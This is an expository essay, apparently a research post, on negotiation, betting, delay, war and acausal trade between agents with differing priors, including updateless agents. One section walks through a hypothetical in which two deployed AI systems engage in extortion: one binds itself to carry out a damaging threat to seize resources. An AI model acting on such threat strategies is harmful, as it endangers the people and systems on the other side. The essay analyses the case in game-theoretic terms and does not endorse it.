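In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind that moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. One owner wants it to reach goal 1 and is certain every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and thinks the agent has a 20% chance of slipping to a neighbouring square on each move.

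On a lake where moves always succeed, the agent set off for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25, so eight in a row multiplied it by about six. The agent then turned toward goal 1. On a slippery lake, its first move slipped. The first owner had given slipping a probability of zero, so that owner's weight fell to zero for good, and the agent went to goal 2.

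Desai and his co-authors also estimated what the losing owner would expect at each stage, by simulating the rest of the journey 100 times under that owner's beliefs. The owner who wanted goal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned, then expected much less. The owner who wanted goal 1 lost hope after the first slip. The researchers point out that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

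The experiment uses only one tiny map, and NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2018) asked for more. One reviewer also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else, or that they could state their beliefs precisely enough. Critch concedes part of this. He grants that the theorem doesn't settle what the starting weights should be, since a policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto-optimal, and that the owners may have reason to misreport their beliefs. He defends Pareto optimality on practical grounds, arguing that if two nations see that they could both gain more from a different policy, they may each build their own machine and compete.

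The temptation to leave also explains why the timing of the agreement matters. In *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo (2021) study experts with the same utility function but different priors who must choose a policy together. If they bargain in advance over a rule that fixes a choice for every possible dataset, the result is Pareto-optimal. If they bargain only after seeing the data and updating, their choices can be worse for all of them whatever the truth is. Bargaining gives more weight to the experts who expect the least benefit from a change, and these sceptics are also slower to change their minds, so the group reacts too little to the evidence.

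Alice and Bob would lose in a simpler way by waiting, because they would have nothing left to bet on once the robot had seen the colour. But agreeing in advance helps only if the experts can resist every later attempt to renegotiate, which Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo consider unrealistic in many settings.

### What survives for updateless parties

An updateless party seems ideally suited to such a deal. It ranks joint policies by its prior, so it still approves of the agreed policy after losing the bet. Critch's two steps depend on different assumptions, though, and a predictor can upset both. (The arguments in the rest of this subsection and the next two follow from his proof and the definitions, and don't come from the literature, except where a source is named.)

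The weighted sum requires no assumption about updating, but it does require that a machine choosing between two policies at random gets an expected payoff between those of the two policies. This is true if the predictor also forecasts the random draw, or if it responds to a 50% chance of paying with a 50% chance of a reward, but not if it punishes randomness.

Suppose a machine has three policies. The first is worth 30 to Alice and 0 to Bob, the second is worth 0 to her and 30 to him, and the third is worth 14 to each. If the machine can toss a coin to choose between the first two, each owner expects 15, so both prefer the coin toss to the third policy. But suppose a predictor ruins any machine that randomises. The third policy is then Pareto-optimal, but it doesn't maximise any weighted sum of the owners' payoffs. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted sum is 14, while at least one of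 the other two policies scores 15 or more. Maximising a sum with two positive weights still gives a Pareto-optimal policy, but not every Pareto-optimal policy maximises such a sum.

The step-by-step rule, however, fails when payoffs in one branch depend on what the machine would do in another, because the sum can then no longer be separated into one term per observation. Critch notes that his model treats the machine as separate from its environment, which is wrong for a machine that others can copy or simulate. He adds that nobody knows of a comparable step-by-step rule for such cases.

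Suppose one machine acts for Rosa and Emil in the joint mugging, and both again care about their total money. The machine starts with equal weights and sees heads. Both owners agree that paying now costs 200 dollars and brings in nothing in this branch, so under the step-by-step rule the machine refuses, whatever the weights are. But the policy of paying is worth 900 by Rosa's prior and −90 by Emil's. With equal weights, the weighted sum is 405, while refusing is worth zero. A machine that chooses whole policies therefore pays unless Rosa's starting weight is below 1/11.

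Part of the rule still works if, as in the earlier example, Rosa and Emil first watch ten tosses of the coin and the predictor takes that record as given. The machine can then use different weights for different records. Rosa gave five tails in ten about 16 times the probability that Emil did, so the machine multiplies her relative weight by that factor when it sees that record. It must then solve the rest of the problem for heads and tails together.

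### Paying a lost bet without enforcement

A single machine can carry out a whole joint policy, but two separate agents each control only their own part of it. In the bet between Rosa and Emil, Rosa owes 100 dollars on heads and Emil owes 400 on tails. If the coin lands heads, no court will enforce the debt, and the two will never deal with each other again, then an agent in Rosa's place who updates on the result keeps the money.

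An updateless Rosa still values the bet at 150 dollars, but that isn't enough to make her pay. Under her prior, the value of her policy depends on what Emil would have done if the coin had landed tails.

| What Emil does on tails | Value if Rosa pays on heads | Value if she keeps her money |
|---|---|---|
| Pays whatever she would have done | 150 | 200 |
| Never pays | −50 | 0 |
| Pays if he forecasts that she would have paid | 150 | 0 |

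She pays only in the last case, which requires that Emil can forecast her policy and that his own payment depends on the forecast. Likewise, on tails Emil would pay 400 dollars only if that made her pay on heads. By his prior, paying costs him 20 dollars on average and her payment is worth 95. Both keep to the bet if each does so only because the other would, but it is also stable for neither to pay because each expects the other to default.

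The bet can work even if the forecasts are poor. Suppose that one agent's keeping to the bet raises by q the chance that the other keeps to it in the other branch. Rosa pays if q is above 1/4, and Emil pays if it is above about 0.21. Raising Emil's stake lowers Rosa's threshold and raises his in proportion, so the product of the two thresholds is always 1/19, which is Emil's prior odds for tails divided by Rosa's. They can find stakes that work for both whenever q is above the square root of 1/19, or about 0.23. This minimum is lower the more their priors differ. If they had a common prior, the product would be 1, and even perfect forecasts would leave them with nothing to gain.

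### Betting after the result

If the forecasts are good enough, Rosa and Emil don't need to make the bet before the toss. Suppose they first meet after both have seen heads, and Emil suggests settling the bet they would have made. Two updaters would not settle it, because both would know that Emil is asking for a gift of 100 dollars.

An updateless Rosa uses her prior to evaluate her policy. Agreeing to the bet is worth 150 dollars by that prior, so she pays, if three things would have happened on tails: the two would have met, someone would have suggested the same bet, and Emil would have paid his 400 dollars because he predicted that she would pay on heads. Emil plays the role of the predictor in counterfactual mugging, except that he has his own prior and also expects to gain.

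This doesn't oblige her to accept every bet she has already lost. If Emil would suggest bets only after winning them, she would have received nothing on tails, so the policy of agreeing is worth −50 dollars and she refuses. The total she can lose is also limited. With the risk-averse preferences in Wilson's example, she would give up 31 of her 100 dollars, and after that no further bet would appeal to both of them. Milgrom and Stokey's traders also stop once they reach an ex ante Pareto-optimal arrangement. But updaters lose the opportunity if they don't bet in time, while updateless agents can still bet late.

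### Spurious unanimity

Even if both parties welcome these bets, other people may have no reason to. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) that unanimous approval carries no weight when the parties approve for contradictory reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest want it because they expect it to bring a little convenience and leave the old way of life alone. Mongin thinks that an international organisation should not treat this unanimous support as a reason to fund the bridge.

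Mongin's formal version is almost identical to Critch's cake example. One person thinks an event is likely and prefers the outcome c to the outcome c′. The other thinks it unlikely and prefers c′ to c. Both will favour a plan that produces c if the event happens and c′ if it doesn't. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of subjective probability, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people's probabilities differ at all and their preferences conflict over some pair of outcomes. The two people's reasons for favouring the plan conflict, so an observer who has only those reasons to go on has no basis for judging it. Mongin doesn't conclude that the plan is bad or that either person is irrational.

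Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler turn the complaint into a test by comparing two mathematically identical trades. In one, Alice likes apples and Bob likes bananas, and they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks the price of oil will probably be above 100 dollars a barrel in a year, Bill thinks it probably won't, and they bet on it. The trades differ because Ann and Bill can't both be right about oil, while nobody has reason to talk Alice out of liking apples.

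Under their *no-betting* criterion, a change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is some single belief that would make them all prefer it if they shared it. The oil bet fails this test. A start-up founder who is 90% sure of success can still sell half her profits to an investor who puts the chance at 30%, because both would want the deal if they both put the chance at 90%. The deal doesn't depend on their difference in beliefs, and it shares a real risk. An observer can apply the test without knowing what anyone believes. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, propose a stricter version in which everyone must prefer the change under each party's beliefs.

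The cake bet fails both. If Alice and Bob agree that red has probability p, Alice prefers the bet to an even split only when p is above 2/3, and Bob only when p is below 1/3. Rosa and Emil's bet also fails, because it only moves money between people who value it equally.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, go further and condemn some bets. In their example, the economist Joe Stiglitz bet 100 dollars against the same Wilson who wrote about risk sharing. Stiglitz was 90% sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Wilson was 90% sure that it didn't. They had to cut the pillow open to settle the bet, and the winner would pay 50 dollars to replace it. Each expected to gain 35 dollars, although together they were certain to lose 50.

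Brunnermeier and his co-authors call an arrangement inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, using the same average for everyone. Both the pillow bet and the cake bet are inefficient in this sense. At any common belief, the utilities from the cake bet add up to 30, while those from an even split add up to 40. The no-betting criterion is more cautious. It doesn't rank the pillow bet above leaving the pillow alone, but because both men want to bet, it doesn't rank leaving the pillow alone above the bet either.

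The stronger verdict assumes that the observer knows somebody's beliefs are distorted. Brunnermeier and his co-authors consider people who misread evidence, for instance from overconfidence, and explicitly set aside differences in priors. Their criterion therefore doesn't automatically apply to two updateless agents that have not misread the evidence and differ only in their priors.

Someone who reads priors as values, as Wei Dai suggested, can reply more directly that Rosa and Emil are in effect trading apples for bananas, so their unanimity isn't spurious. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a related view, on which probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of someone's preferences and betting on oil is no different from swapping fruit. They call this view "logically coherent and often theoretically appealing" but don't adopt it. They observe that people consult experts about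 probabilities and criticise each other's estimates, while nobody consults an expert about whether to like bananas. They add that economists keep utilities fixed and let probabilities change with new information.

By that last test, an updateless agent's prior looks more like a utility, since new information never changes the prior it acts on. A bet that Rosa and Emil settle after seeing heads is also a strange case of spurious unanimity, because both know that the agreement will move 100 dollars from her to him. Gilboa and colleagues don't consider agents of this kind. Still, the reply works only if the prior is a value, which is implausible in the pillow case. It is more plausible that Stiglitz had an opinion about the stuffing. If he had instead cared nine times as much about what happens when pillows contain natural down as about what happens when they don't, the 50 dollars would have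 been the cost of a transfer both parties wanted, and nobody would have had grounds to object.

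## Threats and delay when the parties' priors differ

In the last section, both sides could gain because their priors differed. Different priors can also prevent a deal that both sides would prefer to a fight or a long wait.

### A threat that misjudges its target

An example posted on LessWrong in 2020 involves two AI systems deployed by different developers. One, the threatener, announces that it will do something very damaging unless the other, the target, hands over resources. Some threateners can bind themselves to carry out a threat, and others can only bluff. Both kinds make the same announcement, so the target has to rely on its prior probability p that a threatener is the binding kind.

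Suppose the target loses 10 if the threat is carried out and 2 if it gives in. If p is the probability it assigns to the threat being carried out when it refuses, it expects to lose 10p by refusing, so it gives in if p is above 0.2. A threatener that can bind itself does so only if it expects the target to give in, since carrying out the threat is bad for both sides. To predict the target's choice, the threatener needs the target's p. If it assumes that the target shares its prior, it checks whether its own probability is above 0.2 instead.

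Let the threatener's prior be 0.5 and the target's 0.1. The threatener calculates that the target would lose 5 on average by refusing, expects it to give in, and binds itself. The target calculates that it would lose 1 on average by refusing, and refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. This happens whenever the threshold, here 2/10, lies above the target's prior and below the threatener's. If the priors were swapped, the threatener would not bind itself, although the target would have given in. With a common prior, the threatener predicts the target correctly and never has to carry out the threat.

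### When each knows the other's prior

The damage came from the threatener's mistake about the target's prior. If the threatener had known that the target's p was 0.1, it would have foreseen the refusal and not bound itself, even though the two would still have disagreed about how common binding threateners are.

The threatener might have made a smaller demand instead. A target with a p of 0.1 expects to lose 1 by refusing, so it will give up anything worth less than 1 to it. Knowing each other's priors therefore keeps the threat from being carried out but doesn't prevent extortion, though a sceptical target loses less. Every target thus has a reason to understate its p, so the threatener can't trust what it says. If the threatener has to guess, it may risk a demand that the target refuses. Suppose it gains 2 from a successful threat and loses 3 from carrying one out. It then expects to gain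 by binding itself whenever the target is more than 60% likely to give in, so nearly 40% of such threats could be refused and carried out.

Knowing each other's priors does less for updateless agents, because they may have adopted policies that ignore what they learn. Suppose an updateless threatener's prior is that 90% of targets forecast its policy and yield if it never backs down, while 10% refuse whatever it does. Binding itself against everyone is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. If it spared targets that it knew would refuse, the forecasting targets would refuse too, and it would gain nothing. An updateless target, meanwhile, gives a probability of 5% to threateners that never back down, and thinks that the rest threaten only those who would yield. Refusing costs it 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, and yielding costs it 2, so it refuses. When these two meet, each can know the other's prior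 and policy exactly, and the threatener still carries out the threat. Two updaters would have stopped, because the threatener would have dropped the threat on learning that the target would refuse. (This version is not from the literature. It has the same structure as the crash between two drivers with Rosa's prior.)

### Optimism about who makes the last offer

Parties can lose part of a deal's value without any threats. Suppose Ada and Hugo, the two updaters who watched the coin, are dividing a pie worth 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and nothing after that. Each day chance picks one of them to make an offer, which the other accepts or rejects. Tomorrow's proposer can take the whole pie, because the other gets nothing by refusing. If each is sure of being tomorrow's proposer, each demands 0.9 today. These demands add up to 1.8, more than the pie is worth, so they wait until tomorrow and lose a tenth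 of its value.

Each party knows what the other believes and thinks it is wrong. Neither hides anything or mispredicts the other. Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), measures their optimism about a round as y, the sum of the probabilities they each give to being the proposer, minus one. With a common prior, y is zero. In the two-day game, they wait if 0.9 × (1 + y) is more than 1, or equivalently if y is above 1/9.

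Economists have long explained failures to settle lawsuits by the parties' differing beliefs about who will win. If both parties care only about their expected monetary payoff, they can't settle when the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate by more than their combined legal costs divided by the damages. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) reports estimates from malpractice cases in Florida. Plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96% on average, defendants put it at 30%, and plaintiffs actually won about 50% of the time.

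Yildiz showed that more optimism and more rounds need not mean longer delays. Suppose Ada and Hugo have a fixed number of rounds to divide a pie that loses a tenth of its value after each round, and each player is always sure of making all the remaining offers. Working backwards from the last round gives these results.

| Rounds available | Round in which they agree | Value of the pie by then |
|---|---|---|
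| 2 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 9 or more | 1 | 1.00 |

With eight rounds, both know that if they don't agree now they will wait until the end. Each expects to get the whole pie then, which is worth 0.478 today. These two claims add up to 0.957, so they can agree now, with the proposer offering 0.478 and keeping 0.522. With nine rounds, each is sure of being the proposer who keeps 0.522 in round two. That is worth 0.470 today, and two such claims also add up to less than the whole pie. The same holds with any larger number of rounds, because the other side's optimism prevents a proposer from getting much more than half, and so the prospect of proposing is not worth waiting for.

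This is an instance of Yildiz's *immediate agreement theorem*, which says that two parties agree at once if they are at least slightly optimistic about every round for long enough, their beliefs are common knowledge, and they don't change their probabilities for later rounds when they see who proposes in earlier ones. The result also holds when there is no last round. A sudden loss of optimism can bring the delay back, because it works like a deadline.

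Agreement can also be delayed when the parties' priors are not common knowledge. Suppose Ada is sure that she will make every offer. Hugo may agree with her, or he may be sure that he will make the next offer and she will make all the later ones. If he believes the latter, he won't settle for less than 0.09 today. Ada can offer 0.09 and be certain of a deal, or demand everything and hope that he agrees with her. If she is more than 91% sure that he does, she demands everything, taking the same kind of risk as the threatener that had to guess the other party's prior. A Hugo who expects to make the next offer then turns her down.

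### Three parties at the table

Ali's *Waiting to settle* (2006) extends the model to groups that must agree unanimously. When three people are each sure of making every offer, y is 2, which is higher than two people can reach.

In Ali's example there are five rounds, and the pie keeps 57% of its value from one round to the next. If the group reaches round four, it waits for round five. In round three each person therefore wants 0.57², or about 0.32, which leaves the proposer 0.35 after giving the other two their shares. In round two each person wants 0.57 × 0.35, or 0.20, and the proposer keeps 0.60. Because the proposer keeps so much in round two, each person demands 0.57 × 0.60, or 0.34, in round one. Three such demands add up to slightly more than the whole pie, so the group waits one round and loses 43% of the pie's value.

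With two people, a large prize for one round's proposer makes the previous round's prize smaller, and these swings die down as one works backwards. Whether the swings die down depends on the product of y and the fraction of its value that the pie keeps. If the product is at most 1, the parties agree immediately in any sufficiently long game, as in Yildiz's theorem. If it is above 1, the swings grow, and for almost all such values there are arbitrarily long games that begin with a delay. For the product to exceed 1, members of the group must be, on average, more than twice as confident of proposing as a common prior would allow.

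Most of the loss comes from the time between offers. In one of Ali's simulations, ten people, each certain of proposing, lost 88% of the pie in a single round of delay because the pie kept only 12% of its value per round. As offers become more frequent, the loss in long games approaches zero. This is reassuring for machines that can exchange offers in milliseconds, provided their optimism stays constant.

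### Waiting for the other side to learn

Optimism is more troublesome when evidence will reduce it. The immediate agreement theorem assumes that Ada and Hugo don't learn who tends to make the offers. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) drops this assumption. Both think that Ada makes each offer with some fixed but unknown probability. She starts as if she had seen herself make 8 of 10 offers, and he starts as if he had seen her make 2 of 10. They then watch the same rounds, so after t rounds their estimates of that probability differ by 6/(10 + t).

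Ada expects the coming rounds to prove her right, so she thinks it is worth waiting until Hugo has seen enough to accept her terms. Hugo thinks the same way about her. Yildiz proved that both can calculate at the start when they will settle, and that they will never settle before then. They can't settle sooner because the terms will depend on who makes the offers in the meantime, which is what they disagree about.

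If the pie loses 1% of its value per round, Ada and Hugo let eleven rounds pass and settle in the twelfth, having lost about a tenth of it. (This follows from Yildiz's equations, with numbers chosen for illustration.) Their estimates are still 0.29 apart then, and it would take 584 rounds for the gap to become too small to cause any delay. They settle when learning has slowed so much that another round of it isn't worth losing 1% of the pie. In this model, delay can shrink the pie by about 17%.

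Parties with firmer opinions settle sooner. If Ada had started as if she had seen 48 offers out of 60, and Hugo as if he had seen 12 out of 60, they would have begun just as far apart but settled in the first round, because neither would have had much hope of changing the other's mind.

A negotiator also has less reason to wait for evidence if she expects that it won't persuade the other side. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) study two updaters who see the same endless series of signals about some fact but are unsure how reliable the signals are. If each gives some probability to every degree of reliability, including signals that mislead more often than not, they never come to agree about the fact, and both expect this from the start. They do come to agree on how often each signal will appear, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem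 requires, but they keep interpreting the signals using different priors.

### Delay against an updateless party

None of these models includes an updateless party, so what follows is inferred from them except where a source is named. Suppose Rosa, an updateless agent with Ada's prior, takes Ada's place. If Hugo can't tell what policy Rosa has adopted and treats her like anyone else, there are no cross-branch payoffs, so she bargains as Ada did and all the delays remain. Suppose instead that Hugo forecasts Rosa's policy and responds to it.

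In the two-day game, if Hugo makes the last offer, Ada accepts even a zero share, because she would gain nothing by refusing. Rosa can instead adopt a policy of refusing anything below 90% of the pie on the last day. By her prior, she loses nothing by this, since she is sure that she will make the last offer herself. Hugo is sure that he will make it, so he now expects only a tenth of tomorrow's pie, worth 0.09 today. Rosa still wants 0.9. Their demands add up to 0.99, so they can agree without delay, and Rosa gets nearly everything.

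If Emil, with Hugo's prior, adopts the same policy for the last day, waiting is worth so little to either side that they could agree on almost any split today. But a party that gains from being stubborn on the last day can gain from it on the first day too. If Rosa and Emil both refuse less than 90% throughout, they never agree, which is the kind of clash that commitment races produce.

Delaying to persuade the other side makes sense only if that side might change its terms. If Rosa adopted a policy of ignoring who has made the offers so far, Hugo would lose this reason to wait. The policy serves her badly in branches where the record of offers goes against her, but her prior gives those branches little weight. Yildiz expects bargainers to gain from a reputation as firm optimists, and Rosa could be one without pretending. She might still wait to persuade Hugo, who does learn, so her policy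 would remove only one of the two motives for delay.

If both sides were updateless and ignored the record, the outcome would depend on what they held fixed. If they held only their probabilities fixed, they would be like the firm optimists of the immediate agreement theorem. Two parties who are each certain of making every offer agree at once to split the pie 0.53 to 0.47, if there is no last round and the pie loses a tenth of its value each round. If they held their demands fixed, they might never agree.

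Two updateless parties might avoid a delay that updaters would not. Suppose there are six rounds, and each side is always 90% sure of making the next offer. Updaters wait for the sixth round, which each values at 0.53. Both would prefer a contract that gives the whole pie to whoever makes the offer in round two, which each values at 0.81. Yildiz's survey uses such a contract to show that the delay is wasteful even by the parties' own beliefs. But the contract is a bet, and an updater who loses the draw would rather go on bargaining than accept nothing. An updateless loser could stand by the contract without enforcement if the other side, had it lost the draw, would have conceded only because it forecast this concession. The same condition made Rosa pay her lost bet to Emil.

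### War

The immediate agreement theorem concerns optimism about shares in a future agreement, but a side can win a lawsuit or a war without the other's agreement. In Yildiz's model, if each side is sure that it will be able to walk away with 0.6 of the pie tomorrow, each demands 0.54 today, after discounting, and they can't agree today, however many rounds are left. Similarly, if two nations each give themselves a 70% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.1, both expect 0.6 from war, and no division of the prize gives both that much.

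Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, modelled nations that bargain while they fight, with the fortunes of war moving like a random walk. The nations start with different priors about who would win a fight to the finish. In the model, a new dispute is less likely to lead to fighting if the last war was long. The longer and costlier the last war was, the shorter any renewed fighting tends to be. One would expect both results if long wars bring the two sides' estimates closer together.

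Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that explaining war by different priors is close to saying that nations fight because they like to. They also argued that different priors were unnecessary, since private information can make opinions diverge even under a common prior. Their example has six equally likely states of the world, and country A would win a war in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. A knows only that the state is 2, 5 or 6, and B knows only that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both put A's chance of winning at 1/3. Then both learn that the state is not 3. A's estimate stays at 1/3, while B's rises to 1/2.

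But Fey and Ramsay accept that a common prior rules out some wars that different priors allow. If it is common knowledge that both sides are willing to fight, and that some settlement would be better for both, rational nations with a common prior don't fight, for much the same reason that Milgrom and Stokey's traders don't bet. Slantchev and Tarar (2010) dispute how far this reasoning extends. In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, they reject a later and more general argument by Fey and Ramsay that mutual optimism can't cause war, and argue that it can in ordinary models of bargaining with private information.

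Smith and Stam (2006) rejected the criticism of their model. Yildiz's theorem gives them a partial defense against the charge that it is nearly a tautology, because the theorem shows that different priors don't automatically produce conflict. Two very optimistic sides may settle at once, depending on deadlines, learning and what each can take without the other's consent. Fey and Ramsay also ask what different priors could represent, if not differences in education, culture or experience. Yildiz's survey cites one-off events, such as how a particular mediator will behave, about which people with the same information can reasonably disagree.

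Different priors might also affect how wars between updateless parties end. Two updaters who each began by believing they had a 70% chance of winning can settle once both have learned from the battles who is stronger. An updateless party may have adopted a policy of fighting on because, by its prior, rivals who forecast that policy would probably never attack. If a rival attacks anyway, the party can still refuse to settle even when both sides agree about who will win.

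## Acausal trade between agents who weigh possible worlds differently

The threats and wars of the last section require parties who can reach each other. In *acausal trade*, agents who can't affect or contact each other make an exchange, each acting on a prediction of the other's policy. Rosa and Emil did something similar when they settled a bet they had never made, because Rosa paid for what Emil would have done if the coin had landed tails. But Rosa and Emil could meet and discuss terms, while parties to an acausal trade have to work out everything about each other, including each other's priors, without communicating.

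### How a trade can work without contact

Suppose Iris cares about forests and Jonas cares about observatories, whichever world the forests and observatories are in. They live in separate worlds with no connection between them. Iris's world has plenty of forest and hardly any observatories, and Jonas's has the reverse, so each could give up a little of what they want to provide a lot of what the other wants.

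Before Iris builds an observatory, she must think it likely enough that someone like Jonas exists and cares about what happens in her world. She must also know his values well enough to serve them, and expect him to know hers. As with the lost bet, she has a reason to build only if he plants forests because he predicts that she builds observatories. Jonas needs matching beliefs about her.

This looks circular, but so did DupocBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a case in which two such programs, both called FairBot, run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Each finds its proof and decides to cooperate before either prints anything, so neither output can affect the other program's decision. Someone who counts only causal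 effects might advise one FairBot to print "defect" at the last moment. But a program that would do this is not a FairBot, and its partner would not have found a proof that it cooperates.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes acausal trade as negotiation by mutual simulation and thinks it is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems.

### Two possible worlds and two priors

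Different priors can prevent a trade of this kind, or bring about one that should not happen. (The model that follows doesn't come from the literature. Its results follow by arithmetic.)

Iris lives in world X and Jonas in world Y, and only one of the two worlds is actual. In X, Iris can pay a cost c₁ to provide a benefit b₂ by Jonas's values. In Y, Jonas can pay c₂ to provide b₁ by hers. Let r be an agent's prior odds of Y to X. If each pays only because the other would, the trade is worth p(Y) × b₁ − p(X) × c₁ to Iris, so she gains if

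r > c₁ / b₁.

Jonas gives up c₂ in Y and receives b₂ in X, so he gains if his own r is below b₂ / c₂. In the table, c₁ and c₂ are both 1.

| Benefit to each | Iris's odds of Y to X | Jonas's odds of Y to X | Value to each, by their own prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 0.2 |

If each benefit is 3 and both agents consider the two worlds equally likely, both gain from the trade. If each thinks its own world is four times as likely as the other's, each expects that it will probably give rather than receive, and the trade fails even though they agree on the size of every loss and benefit.

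With benefits of 0.5, Iris accepts only if she thinks Y is more than twice as likely as X, and Jonas accepts only if he thinks X is more than twice as likely as Y. No common prior could satisfy both conditions. But if Iris thinks Y is four times as likely as X, and Jonas thinks the reverse, both accept because each expects mostly to receive. Their agreement is spurious unanimity if their odds are beliefs, but an ordinary exchange if the odds measure how much they care about each world.

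Lopsided odds don't prevent trade if both sides share them. Suppose both put the odds of Y to X at 1 to 4. Iris refuses the trade with benefits of 3, which is worth −0.2 to her. If she instead does a favour half as big, the trade is worth 0.2 to her and 1 to Jonas. When costs and benefits grow in proportion, the two can find sizes that suit both whenever

(b₁ / c₁) × (b₂ / c₂) > r₂ / r₁,

where r₁ is Iris's odds and r₂ is Jonas's. With benefits of 3, the left side is 9. If each thinks their own world is four times likelier, the right side is 16, so they can't rescue the trade by changing the sizes.

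### What Iris can learn and what she has to guess

Iris can tell that X is actual by looking around. An updater in her place would lower r to zero and keep her forest. An updateless Iris builds the observatory anyway, for the same reason she would pay in counterfactual mugging. She calculates with the r from her prior. If she had started with odds of 1 to 4, she would refuse both before and after seeing which world she was in. Two updateless people with Iris's values and these different priors could live in X, see the same things, and never agree about whether to build.

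Iris also has to predict whether Jonas would accept, which depends on his prior. Suppose both have even odds and the benefits are 3. Iris thinks there is a 70% chance that someone in Jonas's position favours his own world four to one and so refuses. By her prior, paying is then worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.05, so she refuses. If Jonas predicts this, he refuses too. They lose a trade that each would have valued at 1, and neither finds out. In general, Iris pays only if her paying raises the chance that Jonas pays by more than c₁ / (r₁ × b₁), which is one third in this case.

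The threatener who misjudged its target's prior could at least have looked for evidence about the target. Iris has only her general views about what priors agents in other worlds have, and those views are part of her own prior. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, its author reported seeing no convincing argument that most superintelligences will converge on beliefs that let them coordinate well. The author worried that superintelligences may start with quite different priors and commit themselves before their opinions have time to converge.

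Some agents will favour their own world because of how they came about. Suppose developers train an AI on data about our world and then make it updateless, so that the data are part of its prior, as the digits of pi were in Demski's example. It gives almost no weight to worlds that contradict the data, so it has almost nothing to gain from their inhabitants. Someone in world Y could build a similar AI with the opposite bias. Trade between mutually exclusive worlds therefore needs agents whose priors leave open which world came about. (This too is an inference from the model.)

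### Distant regions of one universe

X and Y might instead both be real, as regions of one universe that are too far apart to affect each other. Then r measures how much of the universe is like Y rather than X, or how much more the agent cares about one than the other, instead of the agent's beliefs about which one exists. Updaters can trade here too, because Iris doesn't rule out Y by learning that she lives in X.

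*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people who reason alike each choose, without communicating, whether to take 5 dollars or to give 2 dollars to each of the others. Whatever the others do, each is better off taking the 5 dollars. But if they all take it, they get 5 dollars each, and if they all give, they get 38 dollars each. Hofstadter argued that since they reason alike, they should expect to choose alike, and so they should give. He called this *superrationality*.

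Oesterheld argues that a very large universe probably contains many agents who reason as we do but have other values. If they care about what happens far away, they are in much the same position as Hofstadter's players. For example, someone who wants only to reduce suffering may live in a world with little of it left. They could reduce it slightly more or, with the same effort, do a hundred times as much good by the values of agents who also care about art and science. Choosing the second is evidence that art lovers elsewhere, in worlds full of art and suffering, will reduce the suffering. The agents don't need to simulate each other, because similar reasoning takes the place of prediction. Those who benefit don't need to be able to reciprocate either, as long as others who reason the same way can.

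The idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Treutlein's model treats each universe as a player whose *type* consists of its values and opportunities. Each player knows only its own type. All players share a prior over everyone's types, and this is common knowledge.

One of Treutlein's examples has two types of players. A selfish action produces 3 units of value for the player's own type and none for the other, while a cooperative action produces 2 units for each type. Other players are equally likely to be of either type, and players of the same type act alike. With one other player, each player expects 4 units if everyone cooperates and 4.5 if everyone acts selfishly. With ten others, each expects 22 units from cooperation and 18 from selfishness, because a player's own contribution matters less and help from the other type matters more.

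These figures change if players think their own type is more common. Suppose a player expects a fraction q of a very large number of other players to share their type. Each other player is then worth an average of 2 to them if everyone cooperates and 3q if everyone is selfish, so cooperation is better only if q is below 2/3.

When players can divide their resources, the gains from trade shrink faster than their belief that the other type exists. Suppose value grows with the square root of the resources spent, and the two types are otherwise alike.

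| Share of others thought to have the other type | Resources spent on the other type's values | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% |
| 1/10 | 1% | 0.6% |

The figures follow from Treutlein's set-up. In the LessWrong series *Acausal trade*, Armstrong (2017) calls this a "double decrease", meaning that there are fewer partners and each contributes less. If returns diminish faster, as with logarithmic utility, the gains fall more slowly.

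### Private information and different priors

Treutlein's players can disagree about how common each type is even though they share a prior, because each treats their own type as evidence. If types are correlated across universes, each player expects to find more of their own type. In the extreme case, every universe has the same type, so a player who knows their own type is certain that nobody has the other, and no trade is possible.

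Updateless players with a common prior don't have this problem. They evaluate policies using the odds they had before they knew their own types, so they all use the same r. In the extreme case, "everyone is like Iris" and "everyone is like Jonas" are mutually exclusive worlds, as in the two-world model. Updateless players can trade in this case for suitable stakes.

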